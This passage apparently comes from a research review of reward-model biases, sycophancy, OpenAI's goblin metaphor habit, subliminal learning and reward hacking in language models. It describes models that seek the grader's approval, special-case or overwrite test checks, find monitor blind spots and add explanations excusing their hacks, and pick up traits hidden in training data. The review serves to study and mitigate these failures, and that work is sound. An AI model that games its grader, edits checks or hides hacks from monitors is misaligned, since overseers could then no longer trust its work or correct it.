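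Most of these tests strengthened sycophancy, because the unmodified models almost never agreed with false claims that contradicted facts they had learned. The direct evidence on suppressing it is weaker. On questions from TruthfulQA, a collection based on common misconceptions, subtracting the false-agreement direction lowered agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 45.3% and agreement with true claims by only 0.2 points. Subtracting the praise direction left agreement with false claims almost unchanged, at 50.0%, so a developer who removes compliments should not expect the model to stop endorsing errors. The replies contained no praise, so this test could not show whether suppressing agreement also suppresses praise, but the strengthening tests suggest that it would have little effect.

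This separation may help explain why Fein and colleagues' projection did so much damage. The direction they projected out combined both kinds of agreement and came from a reward model's final layer. In the chatbots, the two kinds were furthest apart in the middle layers and somewhat closer in later ones. Projecting out only false agreement at a middle layer might work better, if reward models separate the two kinds in the same way.

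### A length correction that favours taking sides

Lamparth and colleagues also used the Reddit replies to measure how sycophancy relates to length. Across 14,375 replies from the eight models, those that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the model and the post. The separate verdicts were not reliably linked to reply length. One likely reason for the difference is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than telling them they were right.

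Because the correlation is negative, a penalty on length would also tend to favour replies that endorse the poster, just as it favours confident answers when hesitant ones are longer. The light-training formula gives a rough size. With 38.7% of replies endorsing the poster, the covariance between endorsement and length is

−124.5 × 0.387 × 0.613 ≈ −29.5 characters

At β = 1, a penalty of 0.001 points per character, like the one Huang and colleagues tried, would then raise the share of endorsing replies by about 0.001 × 29.5 = 0.03, or three percentage points. If a reward model already scores long replies lower, cancelling that bias would instead make endorsement rarer.

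This estimate comes from comparing different models' replies, because the dataset has only one reply per model and post. It assumes that the same relation holds among one policy's possible replies to one post. It also treats all the variation in endorsement as variation between replies to the same post, which probably makes it too high. The earlier training runs with a length penalty cannot settle the question, because their test of sycophancy counted abandoned correct answers. A model might start taking sides more often without abandoning more correct answers.

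### Pleasing whatever does the grading

A policy may have learned a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The grader can be a reward model, a program that marks a test, or a monitor on a deployed system. A developer who corrects agreement, praise and length separately assumes instead that the policy has learned a separate habit for each.

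Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model with an objective of this kind. They first trained a language model on artificial documents about errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors described in the documents that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Four teams later investigated the model without knowing how it was trained, and three discovered its objective.

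To look for reward-seeking in models that nobody had deliberately given such an aim, Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on artificial papers and news articles which implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy read documents that implied the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. They then compared how often each copy used list comprehensions:

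grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The opposing authority is meant to rule out simpler explanations. A model that had only read that graders like list comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users like them too, or simply because the documents mentioned them.

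The researchers applied the test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, even when the grader's supposed preference conflicted with the user's or the developer's. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more than the early version's did.

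To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood itself judged had learned hacking less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each copy had learned to please.

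Correcting biases one at a time would not remove a policy's aim of raising its score. Suppose a policy shows a feature more often the more it believes the grader rewards that feature. If developers stop rewarding flattery, the policy's belief about flattery changes and the flattery stops. But the policy still acts on its beliefs about the grader, so it will adopt any other feature it thinks will raise its score. Unlike the proxies in insurance and advertising, that feature need not correlate with the one that was removed. The policy could add chocolate to recipes, for example, only because it believes the grader rewards that too. Developers could correct dozens of biases and see each one disappear on its own test while the aim survived. The grader gap is a better test for the aim because it measures how strongly behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, whichever features the grader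 currently rewards.

A reward-seeking policy would behave well under an error-free grader, as long as it believed it was being graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that it might behave differently where nobody grades its work. Training against misbehaviour may also change nothing but its beliefs about what earns reward.

Evidence that ordinary training produces such an aim is still limited. Marks and colleagues instilled the aim deliberately, so their study shows that it is possible and that it extends to new biases, but not how often it arises. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, and most of the tests concerned coding style. Højmark and colleagues' definition also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Neither study corrected a series of biases and then checked whether the aim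 had survived, so the argument that it would survive rests on how such a policy is defined. A reward signal that favoured agreeable answers would be enough to explain the GPT-4o episode without such an aim.

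## OpenAI's goblin habit after its reward was withdrawn

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o could not show what removing only the faulty reward would have done. A fault in later models comes closer to showing this. From late 2025, ChatGPT used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces much of the habit to a single reward signal, which the company then removed.

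### Tracing the reward

In November 2025, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used "goblin" and "gremlin", after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words a few times asked the investigators to include them in their check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no base rate, and use of a very rare word can nearly triple without most users noticing.

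Tests before release often miss such habits. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that a deployed model answers more requests, and more varied ones, than its developers can sample. If a habit shows up in one answer in 100,000, a test of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. A third of all mentions still came from responses that didn't use Nerdy.

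The prompt alone might have explained the difference, so OpenAI also checked the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As with length, comparing answers to the same task is the right check, but the figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher those outputs scored.

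OpenAI doesn't explain why the signal favoured creatures. Mentioning them may have been an easy way to sound playful. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a commentary on the case, calls them the shortcut the model converged on.

### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the exact solution for a trained policy, the reward would have affected only responses given under that prompt, because the formula treats each prompt separately. In OpenAI's training runs, however, as goblin mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

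The habit probably spread beyond the Nerdy personality because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose training adds a constant c to the log-odds of a rare word wherever it might occur. The word's probability then grows by a factor of about e^c, whatever its starting rate. With c = 1.1, a word that appeared in 1 in 100 answers under Nerdy and 1 in 7,800 elsewhere would become about three times as common in both. The increase elsewhere is tiny in absolute terms, but it applies across the other 97.5% of responses.

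Rewarded behaviour spreads in other experiments too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to strengthen one trait at a time in three models, then measured the effect on others from a list of 24. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target. Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions of the side effects of fine-tuning had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Both studies concern spread from one trait to another, while OpenAI saw the same habit spread from one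 prompt to others, which seems an easier step.

### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI also describes a slower route through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, often including some from a model's own outputs. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and reinforcement learning then made goblins more common in the model's outputs. When developers reused such outputs as fine-tuning examples, the model became even more likely to mention goblins, including in any outputs they later collected from it.

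A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say how many, or what share of them a model had written, so the loop is plausible, but how much it contributed is unknown.

Some invented numbers show how such a loop behaves once the reward stops. Suppose people use the word in 1 answer in 10,000, and the reward triples whatever rate a model starts with. Half of the next model's examples come from the rewarded model and half from people, and each new model copies the average rate in its examples. Per 10,000 answers,

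next rate = ½ × (3 × current rate) + ½ × 1

so the rate climbs from 1 to 2, then 3.5, then 5.75. If the developers now remove the reward, the 3 in the formula becomes 1. The next model still mentions goblins 3.4 times per 10,000 answers, and the one after that 2.2 times. The excess halves with each model only because human examples dilute it. If every example came from the previous model, the rate would stay at 5.75 indefinitely.

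More reinforcement learning with a neutral reward would not help either. If a goblin answer and a plain one get the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy. Removing a preference from the reward stops new reinforcement but doesn't undo what the model has already learned. If a rare word appears at four times its old rate, developers would have to penalise it by β · ln 4, or about 1.4β, to restore that rate. Otherwise they would need to start from a different model or retrain on examples without the habit.

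### Four fixes

OpenAI made four changes.

| Change | What it acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026 | The prompt that drew out most goblins | The model's weights |
| Removed the reward signal | Reinforcement in later training | Existing models and their outputs |
| Filtered creature words from training data | Examples for later training | Existing models, and metaphors without those words |
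| Told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | Output in one product | The model's weights |

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but the drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. Mentions would have fallen by about 66% even with an unchanged model if all of Nerdy's users had switched to the default style.

GPT-5.5 provides better evidence that the habit persisted. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with this model, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the post does not say whether the goblin-favouring reward was still active for part of that training. The increase could have come from further reinforcement, from the fine-tuning examples or from habits already in the model that training started from. GPT-5.5 therefore shows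 that a personality's habits can remain after the personality is withdrawn, but it does not isolate the effect of withdrawing the reward.

OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. The instruction, which Willison (2026) published on 28 April, bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals and creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), the ban appears twice in instructions more than 3,500 words long. OpenAI's post also gives users a command that starts Codex without the ban.

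The Codex instruction did not cover ChatGPT. On 5 May, a writer for TidBITS reported that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins, including a "filesystem goblin" and a "spreadsheet goblin", during a long conversation about a presentation. He then added a goblin ban to his ChatGPT settings. This is one conversation with an unnamed model, and the repeated mentions are not independent evidence because a chatbot can pick up a word from its own earlier replies.

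An informal outside test found much less. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports asking five GPT models, ten times each and without a system prompt, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, and the post treats the results as evidence against an origin in human-feedback training. Ten answers per model are too few to support that, because a model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers would still have about a 6% chance of not mentioning them in any of the ten. The habit also concerned metaphors, which a short question about fantasy may not prompt. The same post cites traffic data from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, as evidence that the habit was real. Arena said it ran GPT-5.5 without any instruction against gremlins.

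### What a word filter catches

Filtering out only "goblin" and "gremlin" would not have been enough, because OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. These creatures were already in the data alongside the goblins, so the model had not adopted them later as replacements.

OpenAI also looked at "frog" and found that most uses were legitimate. Presumably people ask about frogs more often than ogres, so the two words needed different treatment. But raccoons and pigeons are real animals too, so a filter that matched only on the words would also delete sensible answers about urban wildlife. A reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that even "gremlin" has an ordinary technical use, since engineers have long used it for mysterious faults. OpenAI does not say how many examples it removed or whether anyone reviewed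 them.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that make this problem easier to see: the share of answers that contain a pattern, and the share in which at least one use of it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If "frog" appeared in 50 of 10,000 answers and was out of place in 5, a filter on the word would delete nine good answers for every bad one. If "goblin" appeared in 20 and was out of place in 18, the filter would delete nine bad answers for every good one. A program can count the first share by matching words, but estimating the second requires someone to judge each use in context.

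A word filter also misses the same habit when it is expressed with different words. One metaphor that TidBITS collected compares file conversion to a goblin wearing a necktie. If "clerk" replaced "goblin", the sentence would pass the filter and be just as whimsical. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows that the creature ban in the Codex instructions comes right after a ban on a sentence pattern in which the model promises to do one thing and "not" another. No list of creatures or other unusual words would catch that pattern.

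*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on models' overuse of emphatic self-correction, argues that if preference training can make single words such as "delve" more common, it can do the same to whole constructions. It acknowledges that this is an extrapolation, and it does not compare models before and after preference training. Filtered data can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the remaining text, as when examples free of cheating still taught a model to cheat.

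OpenAI doesn't report any new tic replacing goblins. This fits the earlier condition that proxies need a remaining incentive, since OpenAI says it removed the signal that favoured goblins. If it had kept rewarding playfulness and only subtracted points for the word "goblin", raccoons and neckties would have been obvious replacements. However, OpenAI's post doesn't describe a search for substitutes, and other rewards, such as users' ratings, could still favour whimsical answers.

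### Later models

OpenAI did not publish separate results for the reward change and the data filter. To distinguish their effects, it could train four copies of a model that already had the habit, one for each combination of reward kept or removed and data filtered or unfiltered, and then count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. If removing the reward made the habit fade only when the data was also filtered, the old examples would be sustaining it. If the habit persisted even without the reward and with filtered data, the most likely source would be the starting weights or something in the data that the filter had missed.

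OpenAI had found the cause before these later releases, so they could at least show whether the fixes worked in combination. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to 1 October 2026, including for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. A note OpenAI published in September about how its GPT-6 models communicate discusses stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but gives selected examples instead of a rate. One user of Astra complained that its prose was dense and harder to read. Nobody appears to have published a count of creature words for the GPT-6 models that could be compared with OpenAI's figures for the earlier ones.

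## Hack-free examples that still taught hacking

Developers who filter a habit out of their training data, as OpenAI did with creature words, assume that the remaining examples don't teach it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested that assumption on cheating at coding tasks, which is easier to define than a whimsical style. They trained a model only on honest answers, and it cheated more than it had before the training.

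### Honest answers from a dishonest prompt

Each task asked for a short program and listed some test cases, one of which had the wrong expected result. A program could pass them all only by special-casing (returning the wrong result for that one input), which the researchers counted as a hack. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

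On new tasks of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned on honest answers with the system prompt left in, and hacking fell, so deleting the prompt caused the increase. A model trained only on hacks, with the prompt left in, hacked only slightly more than the model trained on honest answers without the prompt. A reader of the post objected that this comparison is uneven, because a model that sees the prompt next to every hack partly learns to obey the prompt.

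### Reasoning that the filter left in

Each example contained the model's reasoning and its program, and counted as clean if the program was honest. In half of the reasoning traces the model mentioned a test case, in 32% it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noticed that one of the tests was wrong. In one trace, for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the model considered working around the faulty test but wrote the correct function. Azarbal and colleagues think that training on such traces without the prompt taught the model to think about passing the tests without being asked, and that this sometimes led it to hack.

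Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs that show no visible sign of it. This mostly affects students that share the teacher's starting model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. All three still hacked more than they did after training with the prompt left in, so the visible reasoning probably accounts for at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

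The same data could raise hacking in one model and lower it in another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model hacks only if it has first thought about how to pass the tests.

| Model and training | Thinks about passing the tests | Hacks when it does | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before training | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| A, prompt left in | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| A, prompt deleted | 50% | 20% | 10% |
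| B, before training | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| B, prompt left in | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B, prompt deleted | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Honest final answers make both models less likely to act on the thought. Deleting the prompt makes the thought more common, but it already appeared most of the time in model B.

One reader suspected that the language model used as a filter had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that with only 146 examples she could read many herself, and that she had found and removed two or three hacks. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where no judge is needed to identify the hack. Another reader suggested that filtering leaves mostly problems that are hard to hack, where an answer can get no closer to hacking than talking about it. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this objection, because even a problem that often drew hacks could supply an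 honest answer.

The post still faces the objection that it lacks a control. If the reasoning teaches the model to hack, training on the programs alone should remove most of the effect. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. The evidence also comes from one kind of coding task, and the researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

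Subliminal learning needs no visible reasoning. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on the sequences. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on a neutral model's numbers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers also became more likely to give malicious answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

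In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying the trait behind them. Similarly, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a simple classifier was barely better than chance at separating a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.53).

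The theoretical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on the shared starting model. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights, where εΔ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about εJΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs moves by ηεJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

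ηε · ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ηε · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. If Δ came from a gradient step towards praising owls, the student's step also makes it no less inclined to praise them, to a first approximation. For a student with different starting weights, the derivatives are different too, so the expression is no longer a square and may be negative. The argument covers one small step and gives no minimum size for the effect.

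This connection, unlike the proxies in the regression examples, runs through the model's weights, so an auditor with only the text may find no suspicious feature in it. A developer who reuses a model's outputs, as OpenAI did in its fine-tuning, would also need to know which model wrote them and under what prompt.

### Where subliminal learning fails

The effect varies widely by trait and model. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, van der Weijden and colleagues raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favourite politician from 0.06% to 78%. But training the same model on numbers from teacher models that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made it less likely to name those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

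In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some traits don't transfer. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they undid the student's change along that vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Adding the teacher's vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to the original model didn't change its preferences, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer through numbers either.

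The training method also matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose rank sets its capacity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B expressed a preference for wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt.

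Nief and colleagues' title goes too far, though, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, while training all its weights. They also found much weaker transfer between models that didn't share a starting point. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Azarbal and colleagues' test on other models is therefore informative but not conclusive, since a weak subliminal effect could also have reached those models.

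### A preference hidden in a judge's scores

In all of these experiments the student imitates text or predictions. A reward model passes on much less information, only a score for each answer. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that scores can be enough to pass on a preference. A small student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that had been told or trained to love one animal scored them. They compared each run with a matching one whose judge loved a different animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's preference moved detectably towards its own judge's animal.

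These effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035, for example, means the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the runs, and in several cases the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. But when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, the transfer disappeared. This subtractive fix requires a second judge that differs from the first only in the unwanted trait, and a developer who doesn't know the trait exists can't build one.

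### About one hack in eighty examples

If honest examples can teach hacking, a few dishonest ones might do far more harm. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Countdown-Code* using an arithmetic game. A model gets numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. It also returns the file that checks the answer, so it can cheat by editing the check or the puzzle.

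Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and kept the 15,599 that passed a check. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that had fooled the check. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this set and then trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding any answer that passed the same check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, then hacked in 96.3% of its answers. Only two of the eight models tested had learned to hack without seeing the examples first.

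The models were not equally susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, and Llama 3.2 3B's hack rate stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of hacks to 5% in a smaller set of 2,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B's hack rate reached about 80%. That set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original 190, so for this model the proportion of hacks mattered more than the number of hacks.

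When the team removed the hacks before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Cheating would still have earned reward, but the model almost never cheated, so there was almost no cheating to reinforce. This looks like the opposite of Azarbal and colleagues' result. One difference is that nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained much less reasoning about how to get past the check. A developer filtering data should therefore consider how the model produced the honest examples as well as whether they are honest.

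### Changing the training signal

Filtering works on data collected in advance. During reinforcement learning, developers usually run a monitor to flag suspected hacks, then penalise or discard the flagged answers. In December 2025, Wong and other researchers compared such methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that could pass coding tasks by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, it learned to do so in about 79% of its answers. The table shows their results alongside those from Countdown-Code and from a variant of it by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

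| Intervention | What it changes | Where | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect monitor | Reward for hacks | December benchmark | About 0% |
| Discarding, perfect monitor | Which answers update the model | December benchmark | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor wrong at random 10% of the time | Reward for most hacks and some honest answers | December benchmark | 15% on average; one run in three broke out |
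| Penalty for every kind of hack | Reward for hacks | Countdown-Code | Under 20% |
| Penalty for one kind of hack | Reward for that kind only | Ward and colleagues | About 26%, by another method |
| Gradient routing | Which weights learn from flagged answers | Ward and colleagues | Nearly 0% |

The difference between the first two rows is small, but it resembles Azarbal and colleagues' result. Discarding every hack still left answers that solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. These answers became more common during training, and a few real hacks followed. A penalty lowers a hack's score relative to other answers to the same problem, whereas discarding the hack gives the model no signal against it.

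The fourth and fifth rows compare a penalty on all of the forbidden behaviour with a penalty on only part of it. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack, and honest solving continued to improve. Ward and colleagues used a monitor that recognised only one trick, in which the model replaced the check with one that always passes. The model stopped using that trick and instead deleted the rule that each number may be used only once. Both tricks earned the same reward before the penalty, so penalising one left the incentive for the other unchanged. The two teams used different models, but Ward and colleagues got much the same result whatever the size of the penalty.

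Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, explain why random errors do less harm than systematic ones. In their coding tasks, code that compiles earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3 more. Suppose the penalty is also 3 points, the monitor is wrong 10% of the time, and the model can solve 35% of the problems. The average rewards are then

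hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying honestly: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. In general it does so whenever the share of problems the model can solve is more than twice the monitor's error rate. This may be one reason why adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking in their experiments. If the monitor always misses a certain kind of hack, however, that kind earns the full 3.5 points, however accurate the monitor is on average.

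In practice, models found such blind spots. In the December benchmark, a penalty based on a probe of the model's internal activations had prevented hacking in all three runs, but the researchers had trained that probe on examples of the same hack. Wong and colleagues repeated the test with ten longer runs and a probe trained on other kinds of data, and most runs ended in hacking. Training against a language-model judge also failed in most runs. Such a monitor lets the policy raise its score by looking innocent, and the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation excusing them rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29%.

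One response is to change the learning step rather than the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes adjusting each answer's advantage using a signal of shortcut-taking in the model's internal representation. This substantially reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models while their coding performance recovered.

Ward and colleagues go further with gradient routing, adding two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Flagged answers update only the second set, and unflagged answers update both. Before the deletion, up to 38% of the model's answers used the trick that the monitor could recognise. Afterwards, the model almost never hacked and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. The unmonitored tricks never became common, probably because the easy trick was still rewarded during training, which left no incentive to find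 another. The method also relied on training the model, without the removable neurons, on a separate set of coding problems that had no loophole.

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompt. Developers tell the model to exploit loopholes during training and drop the instruction afterwards, hoping the model will associate hacking with the instruction. This is nearly the reverse of what Azarbal and colleagues did. In Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was gone, though honest solving dropped early in training and only partly recovered. In the December benchmark, models hacked little in some runs and learned the hack almost completely in others.

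## A proposal to remove the incentive by cutting a causal path

When Ward and colleagues penalised one way of cheating, their model switched to another, so a developer who penalises tricks one at a time has to know them all. To avoid this, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* keeping the reward's features but recalculating the reward so that a result doesn't count if the agent obtained it through a forbidden route, whatever trick it used.

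### Two routes to a click

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what affects what. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the quantity that training maximises, and circles for everything else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Posts can earn clicks in two ways:

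posts → clicks

posts → tastes → clicks

The first arrow is there because people click on what already interests them, and the second route because posts can also change their interests.

If a causal path leads from an agent's decision through some variable to its reward, the agent may get more reward by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and prove that it is possible in a causal diagram exactly when such a path exists. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political views are an example. Specifying which views a recommender should encourage would be difficult and perhaps unethical, so Farquhar and colleagues remove the reward for changing those views in any direction.

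### Holding tastes to their own course

Suppose a recommender shows a user 100 posts a week for two weeks. The user clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 30% of angry political posts, but after a week of angry posts, the user clicks on 90% of them. Showing only gardening posts earns 100 clicks over the two weeks, while showing only angry posts earns 120 (30 in the first week and 90 in the second), so ordinary training favours the angry posts.

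To calculate the path-specific objective, the designer first picks a default policy, such as showing posts at random, and estimates how the user's tastes would develop under it. For example, interest in angry politics might rise from 30% to 35%, while interest in gardening stays at 50%. The designer then uses these estimated tastes to score the posts that each candidate policy would show.

| Policy | Week 1 | Week 2, tastes as the policy leaves them | Week 2, untouched tastes | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
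|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening posts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Angry posts | 30 | 90 | 35 | 120 | 65 |

Of the 120 clicks on angry posts, 55 came from changing the user, and the new objective leaves them out. In symbols, let U be the number of clicks, a the candidate policy, ā the default, and Z(a) the course that tastes take under a:

ordinary objective = E[U(a, Z(a))]

path-specific objective = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

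The formal definition also subtracts the default policy's own score, but that is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to use proxies, which deleting a feature leaves in place. Suppose the designer had banned angry politics, and posts about celebrity feuds had a similar effect on the user, getting 20 clicks in the first week and 95 in the second. Ordinary training would reward feuds more than gardening, by 115 clicks to 100. If untouched interest in feuds stays at 20%, the path-specific objective credits them with only 40. This works even if the designer never thought of feuds, and however many other substitutes exist. A feature that also gets clicks by an allowed route is still rewarded for those clicks.

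### Discrimination as the reverse problem

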